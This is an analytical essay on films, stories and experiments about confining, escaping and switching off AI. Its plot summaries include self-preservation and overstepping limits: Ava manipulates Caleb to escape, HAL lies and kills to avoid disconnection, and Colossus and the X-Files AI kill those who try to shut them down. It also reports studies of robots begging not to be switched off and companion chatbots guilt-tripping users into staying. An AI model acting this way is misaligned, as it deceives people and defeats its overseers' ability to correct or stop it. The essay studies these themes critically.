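Nathan watches Ava's meetings with Caleb on camera. Ava has learned to cause power cuts, which disable the cameras and let her speak to Caleb privately, but each cut also locks the doors. This is a sensible design, because a prisoner can't escape by cutting the power. During one cut, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. She also seems to be falling in love with Caleb.

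Caleb then learns that Nathan plans to upgrade Ava after the test and wipe her memory, which would erase her personality. He gets Nathan drunk, takes his security card and finds recordings of earlier robots that Nathan also held captive, all made to look like women. Caleb decides to free Ava by reprogramming the doors to open during a power cut.

Nathan has expected something like this and has been listening through a battery-powered camera that works during the power cuts. He tells Caleb that he chose him for his emotional profile, and that the real test was whether Ava could manipulate him into helping her escape. Nathan considers her success proof that she is conscious, and he thinks he has found out in time to stop her. But Caleb suspected that someone was watching and has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava walks out, and she and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava then leaves Caleb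 locked inside, ignoring his pleas, and takes the helicopter that was due to bring him home.

In *Ex Machina*, Ava escapes by persuading someone who can change the locks. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, reviewing the film in *New Scientist*, suggested that its real subject is whether Ava can make a conscious person feel that she is conscious. If so, stronger locks wouldn't solve Nathan's problem, because Ava uses the same skill to pass his test and to escape. He also chose a visitor she was likely to persuade.

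Nathan's failure in *Ex Machina* is harder to dismiss because he isn't careless. He foresees the manipulation and has a second camera ready, but he assumes he can stop any escape he sees coming. He discovers the plan less than a day too late to stop it.

Caleb's wish to help is less clearly a mistake. He is right about Nathan, who is cruel to the robots and intends to erase Ava. Reviewing the film for the journal *Science Fiction Film and Television*, Nick Jones argued that it equates women with machines to criticise the masculine culture that Nathan and Caleb represent. On that reading, Nathan's cruelty weakens the prison because it gives a decent visitor a good reason to open the door. The ending makes Caleb look more like a dupe. Ignatiy Vishnevetsky of The A.V. Club disliked the ending and thought the film turned arbitrarily into a "corny" slasher. Ava's decision to leave Caleb behind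 seems to show that she didn't love him, but not that she was wrong to escape.

### Machines with no room to destroy

In some stories, the AI isn't confined to one room, so a hero would have no obvious place to go to destroy it. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network becomes a mind. People try to shut down the satellites that connect it, but the satellites no longer respond to commands. Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) follows a program that survives by spreading from one computer to another.

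In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government builds a computer, Colossus, inside the Rocky Mountains to control its nuclear weapons. It gives Colossus its own reactor and a radioactive moat so that no enemy can damage it, but nobody has planned a way for its owners to get in. Soon after Colossus starts up, it detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. Both governments agree, but they become alarmed and cut the link when the machines develop a language that no human can follow. Each machine then launches a missile at the other country. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile once the link is back, but the American one destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

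Because the machines can carry out such threats, their makers cannot simply try again. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, has to plan in secret while it watches him day and night. He persuades it that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they need privacy in bed, where they exchange messages. Ava also uses romance and gaps in surveillance to plan an escape, but in *Colossus* the designers behave like prisoners.

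They plan to spend three years replacing the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes, and to overload the computer with a doctored test program. The overload fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. It has also noticed the work on the missiles, and it detonates two of them to teach people not to interfere. At the end of the film, Colossus promises that Forbin will come to love it, and Forbin answers, "Never!" The critic Dave Kehr liked the film but thought the script lacked an effective ending. A containment story normally ends with a trip to the machine's room, but *Colossus* has only Forbin's defiance in its place.

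Gibson returned to the problem in "Kill Switch", an *X-Files* episode he wrote with Tom Maddox about an AI on a network. When the AI's creator, Donald Gelman, develops a virus that could destroy it, the AI telephones rival drug dealers and two US marshals and sends them all to the diner where Gelman is working. He dies in the shooting that follows. The AI can also fire a weapon from a Defense Department satellite at anyone who threatens it.

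This AI is much harder to corner than the COS because it runs on the internet, so the writers give it a physical base. Mulder traces a high-speed data line to a trailer full of hardware in Virginia, and the AI seizes him when he goes inside. *Reopening The X-Files* counts both the virus and the AI's convenient need for a physical base as kill switches. The reviewer found it hard to believe that the AI had such a base, which it apparently built for itself, but could see why the writers included it. Such a clever opponent needs an even cleverer defeat, and the episode had only 45 minutes to provide one.

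Scully loads the virus to make the AI release Mulder. One of its makers, Esther Nairn, then uploads her mind just before the satellite destroys the trailer. The last scene shows a similar trailer in Nebraska, where security cameras follow a boy fetching his football. This second trailer suggests that the heroes destroyed only one of several computers, unlike the blinking light at the end of "Ghost in the Machine", which hints that a single computer might recover.

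Rucker makes a similar objection to *Neuromancer*. He calls the shotgun wired to the AI's forehead "hopelessly outdated", because present-day AIs run on many machines at once and have no single location.

### Trapping the Entity

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) begins with an AI, the Entity, already spread through the world's networks. It has taken over eight of the world's nine nuclear arsenals and plans a war to exterminate humanity. According to GamesRadar's *Mission*, US officials believe they can destroy it only by destroying cyberspace too. The heroes therefore need to get it out of the networks before they destroy it.

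The Entity plans a nuclear war that would wreck the networks it depends on, so it needs to shelter in a data vault deep underground in South Africa. That gives the agent Ethan Hunt and his team a chance to trap it. Hunt recovers the Entity's original source code from a sunken submarine, and his friend Luther makes a data drive to hold the Entity and a "poison pill", a piece of hostile software. Hunt has to take the pill from a villain and connect it to the source code. Grace, a pickpocket waiting in the vault, then has 100 milliseconds to capture the Entity on the drive.

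All this activity helps hide how little there is to fight. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* criticizes the film for having characters spend scene after scene explaining a formless villain that has a master plan and not much else. The film historian Tom Gunning sees the film more favorably, as a celebration of the human body struggling against technology. The two views fit together quite well, since a villain without a body leaves all the physical drama to Tom Cruise, who plays Hunt.

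The plan works. The world's power goes off briefly, and the Entity ends up on the drive. In the last scene, set in London, Grace gives the drive to Hunt, who disappears into the crowd. As SlashFilm's *Mission* notes, the team has contained the Entity, not destroyed it, and the film never shows what Hunt does next.

Critics disagree about whether this counts as an ending. SlashFilm finds it satisfying and fairly definitive. The Federalist's *Why Mission* (2025) sees "no closure" in a hero who walks away with the evil AI in his pocket. Fangirlish (2025) suggests that Hunt's reward is a duty of stewardship rather than a triumph, but notes that the film skips the economic collapse the president feared would follow if anyone neutralised the Entity.

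The script of *The Final Reckoning* gives a good reason not to destroy the Entity while it is in the networks, but that reason no longer applies once the Entity is on the drive. Hunt could presumably smash the drive, and the film doesn't explain why he would keep it. The film ends where many containment stories begin, with one person responsible for a dangerous mind in a small container.

### What the plots take for granted

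These stories usually treat confinement as either complete or absent. Ava is locked in until she escapes, and then she can go anywhere. Harris refuses to give Proteus a terminal, and when it finds one, it takes control of the whole house. The stories leave out the partial limits that real developers rely on. Ava says she would like to stand at a busy road junction and watch people, which is a modest wish, but neither Nathan nor Caleb considers taking her to one under guard. That might have been a bad idea, but it would have raised the question of how much freedom is safe, which is harder to dramatise than an escape.

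The plots also tend to make a single lapse disastrous, such as the spare terminal that dooms Susan or the altered setting that dooms Nathan. This is partly because successful confinement rarely makes a good story, and writers seldom describe failed escapes. SCP-079's file does mention one, in which the computer tried to send itself down a telephone line to a much larger machine and somebody disconnected it. The file covers this only briefly, although it is the only case here in which people notice an escape in progress and stop it.

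Nearly every confined machine wants to leave. Some have a clear reason, such as Ava, who will lose her memory if she stays. Proteus is curious and wants a body. SCP-079 has no stated reason, but it still wants to escape after forgetting almost everything else. Writers rarely imagine a machine that doesn't care about being confined, probably because audiences easily understand a prisoner who wants to get out. Colossus comes closest. It never tries to leave its mountain, because it can rule the world from there, and it is more dangerous than any of the machines that escape.

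*Neuromancer* is the main exception to the idea that escape means disaster. Wintermute gets past the Turing police, joins its other half and spreads through all of cyberspace, which the police existed to prevent. It then pays Case and Molly, and when Case asks what has changed, it tells him, "Things aren't different." It looks for others of its kind and finds signs of one near Alpha Centauri.

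## How is the machine destroyed, and is it shown as a killing?

Unlike Wintermute, most machines in containment stories don't survive, and how the hero destroys them affects how viewers judge the result. Viewers see blowing up a laboratory as sabotage, but can mistake pulling out circuit boards for repair work. A few scenes make viewers feel sorry for the machine.

### Dismantling, argument, explosives and poison

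In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the astronaut David Bowman destroys the computer HAL 9000 by pulling out, one by one, the modules that hold its higher functions. HAL dies slowly, its mind fading as he removes them, which suggests that a mind is made of parts and can be half gone.

On television in the same years, heroes were more likely to argue a computer to death. In *Star Trek*'s "The Return of the Archons" (1967), a computer named Landru keeps a whole planet obedient for the good of the community. Captain Kirk and his officer Spock persuade it that a community without creativity is dying, which means Landru is causing the harm it must prevent, and it burns out. In "The Changeling" (1967), a space probe called Nomad destroys anything imperfect and mistakes Kirk for its creator. Kirk points out the error, which makes Nomad imperfect too. In *The Prisoner* episode "The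 General" (1967), the hero types "Why?" and the computer overloads and explodes, killing its inventor.

The trick of defeating a machine with a contradiction assumes that the machine is purely logical and can't tolerate contradictions the way people do every day. It also means the hero doesn't have to kill anything, because the machine destroys itself. Kirk jokes afterwards that in Nomad he has lost a promising son.

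In the Star Trek episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a computer called M-5 takes control of Kirk's ship during a war game and kills everyone aboard another ship. Its designer has copied patterns from his own mind into it, so it believes that murder is wrong. Kirk asks it what the penalty for murder is. M-5 answers "death" and shuts itself down. The episode presents the shutdown as an execution that M-5 carries out on itself, which makes sense only if M-5 can be guilty.

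In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the characters try to stop an AI before it exists. Sarah Connor knows that Skynet, a military computer, will start a nuclear war when its operators panic and try to switch it off. She sets out to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, but can't bring herself to kill him. "You're judging me on things I haven't even done yet," he tells her. Once he understands what his work will cause, he helps Sarah, her son John and a reprogrammed Terminator robot break into the headquarters of his employer, Cyberdyne Systems. The police shoot Dyson, and as he dies he sets off the explosives that destroy his research.

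At that stage Skynet is only files, chips and prototypes, and viewers have no reason to mourn it. The characters destroy it for much the same reason that the Erewhonians broke their machines, because of what later ones might become. But in *Terminator 2* the same reasoning then applies to a machine that viewers have come to like. The Terminator has a chip in its head that somebody could use to build Skynet, so it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel while John begs it to stay.

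In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI, the central computer that runs nearly everything in a robot company's headquarters, concludes that people will wipe themselves out unless restrained. It sends household robots into the streets to enforce a curfew. Detective Del Spooner destroys VIKI by injecting its core with nanites, microscopic machines that break down artificial brains. Earlier, the head of the company orders the scientist Susan Calvin to destroy Sonny, a robot who says he has dreams, but she secretly destroys an unused robot instead. Sonny did kill his maker, Alfred Lanning, though on Lanning's orders. At the end, Spooner tells Sonny that a machine can't legally commit murder. That leaves open whether destroying a machine can be murder, since a baby can be murdered despite being unable to commit murder.

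A lone hero usually destroys the machine, often with help from a maker who regrets the work. Dyson gives his life, Lanning arranges his own death to put Spooner on VIKI's trail, and Wilczek writes the virus in "Ghost in the Machine". Institutions tend to get in the way, as the police do at Cyberdyne. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* is an exception, because controllers on Earth order the astronauts to disconnect HAL. In the film, Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole plan it in private. A lone hero is more exciting than a committee, but nobody checks the hero's judgement before the machine is destroyed.

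### HAL's disconnection

HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports an antenna fault that the crew can't find, and Bowman and Poole begin to doubt HAL. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock without a helmet and goes straight to HAL's core.

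HAL talks to Bowman the whole time. It first asks what he thinks he is doing. It admits to some "very poor decisions", promises that its work will return to normal and suggests that he take a stress pill. When he starts removing modules, it begs him to stop. "I'm afraid," it says, and then, "My mind is going. I can feel it." It introduces itself as if to visitors, gives the date it became operational and offers to sing. Bowman, who hasn't answered until now, says he would like to hear the song. HAL sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until it stops. Clarke had heard a computer at Bell Labs perform the same song in the early 1960s.

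Kubrick lets viewers hear little besides HAL's voice and Bowman's breathing. HAL seems to lose its most recent abilities first and its earliest lessons last, which may remind people of a relative with dementia. Bowman's near silence also makes the scene harder to watch. He never tells HAL why he is doing this, and when he asks HAL to sing, he could be comforting it or just keeping it busy.

HAL has still killed four people by this point, and the American Film Institute ranked it thirteenth among the greatest film villains. Its pleas also don't prove that it feels anything. Earlier in the film, an interviewer asks whether HAL has emotions. Bowman replies that it acts as though it does, because its programmers wanted the crew to find it easy to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. Most of what HAL says in the core could be an attempt to make Bowman stop.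 The song, which is the part of the scene people remember best, can't be, because HAL is past bargaining by then. But it may tell viewers the least about HAL's mind, since a computer playing back old material isn't good evidence of feeling.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) ask whether Bowman commits murder, although in self-defence, or just carries out necessary maintenance when he disconnects HAL. They think the answer depends first on whether HAL is alive, and they note that life has no generally accepted definition. But life is probably the wrong test, since grass is alive and few people worry about mowing a lawn. If HAL can be afraid, Bowman is doing something terrible to it, even if he has no choice. If he kills HAL in self-defence, he isn't a murderer, but he is still killing it, not doing maintenance.

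Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), makes HAL's disconnection look less final. HAL's maker, Dr Chandra, restarts it and works out what went wrong. HAL had instructions to report information accurately and secret orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. If they were dead, it wouldn't have to lie to them. Later, the new crew can escape only by leaving HAL behind to die. Chandra explains the danger, and HAL agrees to help. HAL is told the facts before it dies this time, unlike in the first film and unlike most machines in these stories.

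### How other stories discourage pity

One way writers can keep viewers from minding a machine's destruction is to have the characters talk about it as a thing. The astronauts in *2001* speak to HAL by name and call it "he", whereas Mulder and Scully stick to "machine" for the COS. People who are sad about a real machine tend to talk as the astronauts do. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) describes a study of Twitter posts about robots that had stopped working, among them the Mars rover Opportunity. Most of the posts addressed the robot as "you" or called it "he" or "she". When vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking, some people wrote that it had been "murdered".

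A story can also make the machine's destruction easier to accept by having it kill somebody early on, and there is some experimental support for this. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 participants judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had acted immorally. They thought afterwards that it deserved less moral concern, and they extended this judgement to other members of its group. The effect applied to the human assistant as well, so the device doesn't depend on a special prejudice against machines.

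At the last minute, a light comes back on in the COS's mainframe, hinting that the machine survived. Viewers stop thinking about what Mulder did and start thinking about what the machine will do next, since there may not have been a death to regret. Viewers get no such relief after HAL's shutdown. When the song ends, a recorded briefing from Earth starts to play, and the film goes on without HAL.

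### Slave revolt or self-defence?

Kanta Dihal takes the machines' side more seriously in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of the book *AI Narratives* (2020). She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved one did it by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving a machine a mind raises a moral problem that giving it muscle power doesn't. Human slaves were right to rebel, so intelligent machines might also be justified in trying to break free. Resenha Crítica's review of the book places her argument in the grey area between a person and a thing. It also quotes the historian E.R. Truitt, who finds that people in the Middle Ages, like people now, wanted to use artificial servants as spies, guards and slaves.

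Dihal's examples include *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* (1982). In *Blade Runner*, manufactured people called replicants escape from slavery in space, and police hunt them down on Earth. According to the opening text, killing a replicant "was not called execution. It was called retirement", a word AI companies now use for withdrawing old models. The replicants' leader, Roy Batty, was built to live only four years. He reaches the top of his manufacturer's headquarters, as the hero of a containment story might, but he is there to ask for more life. His maker can't provide it, and Batty kills him.

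Dihal's third example, Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy, ends less violently. The goddess Athena sets up a city modelled on Plato's *Republic* and brings in robots to do the hard work. Socrates questions the robots as he does everyone else, and one of them answers by planting bulbs so that the flowers spell out words. The citizens then have to argue about whether they have been keeping slaves.

All three works are about groups of workers, but Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* extends the argument to a single confined computer, HAL. On this reading, HAL discovers that minds no more sentient than its own can shut it down, and has to face the horror of being "intelligent property". The COS fits this reading in some ways, since it is property that its owner may scrap. If it is a person, the end of the episode looks like the punishment of a slave who fought back.

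Destroying the machine can be defended on the grounds that it has killed people and will probably kill more. Even if it has a right to escape, that doesn't give it a right to kill bystanders. HAL's three sleeping crewmates had no part in the plan to disconnect it, and Lamana, whom the COS drops in a lift, was not one of Eurisko's owners. Bowman is alone on a ship whose air HAL controls, so his claim to self-defence is about as strong as one can be. He also removes only HAL's higher functions, which is why Chandra can restart it later. Spooner has a good case too, because VIKI's robots are already attacking people. Sarah Connor's case is weaker because Skynet has not yet harmed anyone, though she has unusually good information about what it will do.

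Defenders of the slavery reading can answer that writers chose to make the machines kill. Slaveholders also pointed to dead victims to justify suppressing revolts. After Nat Turner's rebellion killed about 55 white people in Virginia in 1831, militias and mobs killed scores of Black people, many of whom had taken no part. If the rebel in these stories is always a murderer, suppressing the rebellion will always look like defence. This is a fair criticism of the genre, but it doesn't show that any particular hero is wrong, because the danger is real within the story.

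The comparison is also weak because slaveholders denied the humanity of people who were plainly human, whereas nobody can say with the same confidence that a computer is conscious. It may therefore be a mistake to regard a machine as a slave. The stories work better as a way to think about human slavery, which is also how Dihal's chapter uses them.

### Machines that viewers are meant to save

Some stories start from much the same situation but end differently. David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) resembles a friendlier version of "Ghost in the Machine", written two decades earlier. HARLIE is a thinking computer owned by a company whose directors want to switch it off because it doesn't make money. It knows this and discusses it with David Auberson, the psychologist in charge of it. HARLIE tries to make itself necessary to the directors, rather than killing them, by designing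 a much bigger computer for the company to build. It is not entirely honest with them, and Gerrold leaves readers some reason to worry about a machine so good at getting its way.

In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to take the android Data apart to learn how to build more like him. Data doubts that Maddox can put him back together properly and tries to resign from Starfleet, but Maddox argues that Data is property and can't resign. The dispute goes to court, where Commander Riker, whom the judge has ordered to argue against his friend, switches Data off. This badly damages Data's case, because he slumps like any other machine. Captain Picard replies that Maddox's plan could produce thousands of Datas, and that a society that owned them would have made a race of slaves.

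The judge rules that Data may choose for himself, without claiming to know whether he has a soul. Afterwards Maddox, who had been calling Data "it", calls him "he", and she points this out to him. The episode is unusual because an institution decides, and does so before anyone has taken the machine apart. But Data is much easier to defend than HAL would have been, because he has a face, a good service record and friends in the room, and he hasn't hurt anybody.

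In later series, such machines kill people. In HBO's *Westworld* (2016–2022), guests at a theme park kill lifelike robots, and technicians repair them and wipe their memories for the next day's visitors. By the time the robots begin to remember and fight back, viewers have seen many of them die. In the British series *Humans* (2015–2018), a conscious robot named Niska kills a man in the brothel where she has had to work. She later gives herself up and asks to be tried as a person. A trial would let the state deal with a dangerous machine without excusing or scrapping it. But the authorities are no more ready to try her than the Starfleet court would be to try HAL, and she runs away.

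*Black Mirror*'s "Plaything" (2025) shows the risk in feeling sorry for software. In the 1990s Cameron, a lonely video game reviewer, gets a program full of small digital creatures and comes to believe they are alive. An acquaintance finds them and tortures and kills them for fun. Cameron sees this as murder and kills him. He spends the following decades giving the surviving creatures better hardware, then gets himself arrested so he can show a police camera a code that lets them into the state's central computer. They send out a signal, and everyone collapses. The episode ends without revealing whether the creatures have improved humanity, as Cameron expects, or destroyed it. Cameron may be right that deleting them is cruel, but he has given them control of other people without asking anyone.

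### Asking people to switch off a robot

Bartneck and colleagues borrowed the set-up from *2001* to see what people would do when they controlled the switch themselves, instead of watching a character disconnect the machine. Each of 49 volunteers, most of them connected with a Dutch university, spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with a talking robot cat. The robot gave either clever or stupid advice, and it was either polite or pushy. The volunteers knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality for good.

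When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. As a volunteer turned the dial that switched it off, the robot's speech slowed, as HAL's does, and it sped up again if the volunteer turned the dial back. KAZU (2013), a public radio station, reported that people argued with the robot, apologized to it and explained that they had to turn it off.

All the participants eventually switched the robot off. Among the 38 whose results were usable, those with the clever, polite robot took an average of 34.5 seconds, and those with the stupid, pushy one took 11.8 seconds. The researchers advise great care with these figures because each group had only eight to eleven people. Every robot begged, so the experiment can't show how much difference the begging made.

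A larger German experiment tested that directly. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao chatted with some of them about pizza and its birthday, and kept to the task with the others. A voice then told each person that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao cried out that it was scared and asked them not to.

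Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot protest left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched off a protesting robot waited 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for a silent one. When asked why they had left the robot on, eight people said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons were that they thought they had a free choice or were afraid of doing something wrong.

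Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly begged, taking 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for a chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people needed time to make sense of an outburst that clashed with the impression they had already formed. If so, hesitation doesn't measure pity alone, and the COS's plea, which comes after an hour of cold efficiency, might puzzle Mulder as much as it moves him.

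The Dutch volunteers all obeyed an instruction, but the Germans had only permission, and nearly a third of those who heard a plea declined. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, found that people who liked robots were more willing to grant a robot's request to stay on. In the German study, a plea made little difference to people with strongly negative attitudes to robots.

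People can see a robot's shutdown as a death even if the robot never speaks. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm that seemed to watch them. The students then switched it off, supposedly to stop it overheating. The motors cut out at once for half of them and the arm collapsed, and 17 of these 20 described it in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". The arm folded up slowly first for the rest, and 17 of those 20 described something more neutral, such as going to sleep. HAL's shutdown is also slow, but it doesn't seem like going to sleep, because HAL keeps telling Bowman what it is losing.

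Other people are happy to do damage. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so, and most giggled or laughed. The researchers think this may have been a release of tension. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports interviews with people who had expected to hit a robot. One had been looking forward to it: "I wanted to be the first to properly break it."

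### Chatbots, and the difference between watching and doing

There seems to be no published chatbot version of these switch-off experiments, but some studies come close. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a little money by "harming" the model, which would respond with a vivid imitation of suffering. On average they did so in only 1.4 rounds, even though most doubted that an AI can suffer. In an earlier version, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 participants did so in 1.8 rounds on average.

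Such doubts are common. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated ChatGPT's ability to feel pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. People who think this and still turn down money to avoid hurting a chatbot may be responding to the words in front of them, or may just dislike being cruel. The money was also only a small bonus, so they gave up little by refusing it.

Companion chatbots sometimes plead when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with one for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Some of the replies tried to keep them there, for instance by saying that the chatbot needed them. People who got these replies stayed longer and sent up to 14 times as many messages, but Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that some felt angry, guilty or creeped out, so staying to reply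 doesn't mean that they pitied the chatbot. Leaving a chat also doesn't end the chatbot's existence, so deleting a chatbot is closer to what happens in the films. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites research in which users of the companion app Replika felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting it.

The philosopher Tom Roberts thinks such guilt is the exception. He argues that people treat chatbots as fictional characters, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. They can be fond of one and still wipe its memory with few qualms, because they know that little is at stake. This is a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and the Replika users don't fit it well. But it helps explain how a viewer can feel sorry for HAL and be untroubled afterward.

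The experiments show a smaller gap than one might expect between watching a machine being switched off and doing it oneself. People hesitate, apologise and sometimes refuse, but most switch the robot off, even when it begs. They also have much less reason to do it than Bowman has. The robot cat had only offered advice about a board game, and Nao had only asked people about their week, so people can consistently be gentle with them and still cheer when Spooner reaches VIKI's core. A closer test of the plot would have the robot do some harm before begging. Judging by the evidence about immoral chatbots, people would probably feel less concern for it, though nobody seems to have tested this by asking people to switch such a robot off.

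## How common is this ending?

Nobody has counted how often a story ends with a character destroying a contained AI. Researchers, critics and fans have counted AI films in other ways. Their figures suggest that AI is dangerous in roughly half of these films and that people usually win.

### Films in which people win

The closest thing to a count of endings is a fan project, *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, in which the science fiction author Jason Boyd sorted 157 films by how the danger from AI turns out. He labelled 81 "threat averted", 56 "no doom" and 20 "full doom". In the full-doom films, such as *Colossus* and *The Matrix*, machines destroy humanity or rule it for good. People stop the AI in about four out of five of the 101 films where it becomes a serious threat.

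Elsewhere in his text, Boyd gives the number of films as 61 and puts full doom at about one film in nine, whereas his table works out at about one in eight. The figures in the text may come from a smaller, earlier version of the dataset. He also defines a fourth outcome, "threat ongoing", but the table has no row for it, so it is hard to place a film with an unresolved ending, such as *The Final Reckoning*.

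"Threat averted" is also much broader than the ending of a containment story, because it covers any film in which people stop the immediate danger. Boyd puts the first *Terminator* film there, with some hesitation, although Sarah Connor crushes only one robot and Skynet survives. He mentions missiles that don't launch in his definition, which fits *WarGames*, where nobody destroys the computer. He also mentions a killer doll, presumably the one in *M3GAN* (2022), which threatens a family, not humanity. Small-scale threats like this are common. In a study of Western films from the 1970s to the 2010s, described in SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), AI endangers all of society in 15 films and only individuals in 14.

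Nine well-known films show how varied the outcomes are.

| Film | Where the AI is at the start | What happens to it | Does a character destroy a contained AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | On one spaceship | Bowman disconnects it | Yes |
| *I, Robot* | In a company headquarters | Spooner destroys it | Yes |
| *Eagle Eye* | Beneath the Pentagon | Two officers destroy it | Yes |
| *WarGames* | In a military base | It gives up the war | No |
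| *Demon Seed* | In a laboratory | It destroys itself | No |
| *Ex Machina* | In a locked apartment | It escapes | No |
| *Colossus* | Inside a mountain | It rules the world | No |
| *The Terminator* | In a future military network | It survives | No |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Across the world's networks | The heroes trap it | No |

Only three of the nine stories have this ending. The nine are famous examples, not a random sample, so a third shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the true share. People are also safe, at least for the moment, at the end of *WarGames*, *The Terminator* and *The Final Reckoning*, so a count of averted threats would group their endings with HAL's disconnection.

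People also win in plenty of science fiction without AI. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) analysed the top 200 science fiction films and television shows of each decade since the 1950s. In its typical 1950s story, the characters use science to investigate a mysterious threat and then overcome it. Boyd's four-in-five figure may therefore reflect popular films in general more than their treatment of AI. He thinks so too, and points out that total doom is hard to resolve and hard to turn into a franchise.

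Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* argues that dystopian endings now often replace happy ones. One of its examples is *Alien: Covenant* (2017), in which an android defeats the last human who could stop him. The essay doesn't count such endings, and Boyd gives no figures by decade, so it isn't clear whether AI films have become bleaker.

Valdivia Alonso (2026) finds in *AI at war on screen* that films about AI and armed conflict commonly "restore governability" at the end, partly by leaving out things that somebody would otherwise have to acknowledge. "Ghost in the Machine" isn't a war film, but its similar ending looks sinister because the government is still holding Wilczek in secret after the danger has passed.

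### How often the machine is the villain

Stat Significant covered far more films than Boyd. It used a model trained to find AI characters in over 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and label them as friend or foe. About half of the AIs were villains, and this share has stayed steady for seventy years. AI films have become more common, first in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and AI now appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films. If half of those AIs are villains, about one mainstream film in thirteen has an AI villain.

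The article reports no test of the model's accuracy, which matters because most films have no AI. Suppose AI appears in 1,200 of 24,000 films (5%), and the model wrongly labels 2% of the rest as having AI. It would then count 456 films without AI, more than a quarter of its total. The early decades presumably contain few AI films, so a small number of wrong labels could considerably change their share of villains.

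Many fictional AI villains have smaller aims than wiping people out. The COS, for example, just wants to stay switched on. A joke in the article puts the chance of AI seeking "our annihilation" at 50%.

Oliveira and Yadollahi found a similar split in 34 popular films and franchises about robots that interact with people. They coded the stock plots, the relationships between humans and robots, and how the robots' abilities compared with those of real robots. The films tended to emphasise either extreme social skill or, slightly less often, violence, and most of the relationships were either friendly or hostile.

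These figures are a poor guide to what writers believe about AI. Hermann (2023) argues that writers put drama first, and that drama requires certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots or all-powerful systems. The AI may also be a metaphor for another social issue. In a monster-of-the-week series like *The X-Files*, an AI was likely to be dangerous whatever the writers thought about AI.

### Studies that sort AIs by type

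Academic studies mostly sort fictional AIs by type or theme and say little about what happens to them. In 2019 researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, published a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They described four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear:

- People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant.
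- They hope AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that humans will stop needing one another.
- They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them.

The researchers called the last pair "dominance" and "uprising", and most containment stories fit that pair. "Ghost in the Machine" includes both, since the Defense Department wants the COS for itself while the COS is killing people. But even a full count of uprisings would group the robot armies of *R.U.R.* with single computers like HAL.

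*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a 2022 study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, comes closer to measuring confinement. The researchers worked with Japanese critics and a writer to choose 115 fictional AIs. They scored each one on features such as friendliness, consciousness, learning ability, human shape and network connection, and two experts who did the scoring agreed closely. A statistical method then sorted the AIs into four groups by their scores. The largest group had 46 human-like characters. Another 26 were "buddies", such as HAL, which are usually built into a vehicle or piece of equipment. There were also 25 "infrastructure" AIs, including Skynet and Wintermute, and 18 simple, inflexible machines.

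On a scale from 0 to 1, the infrastructure group scored 0.98 for network connection, and no other group scored above 0.11. So nearly four in five of the AIs belong to groups with hardly any connection to a network. They aren't necessarily confined, though, since a human-like robot can walk out of a building. The infrastructure group's most common job was managing facilities, as the COS does, yet the group scored 0.82 for friendliness, compared with 0.56 for HAL's group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that fictional AIs in charge of buildings are usually hostile.

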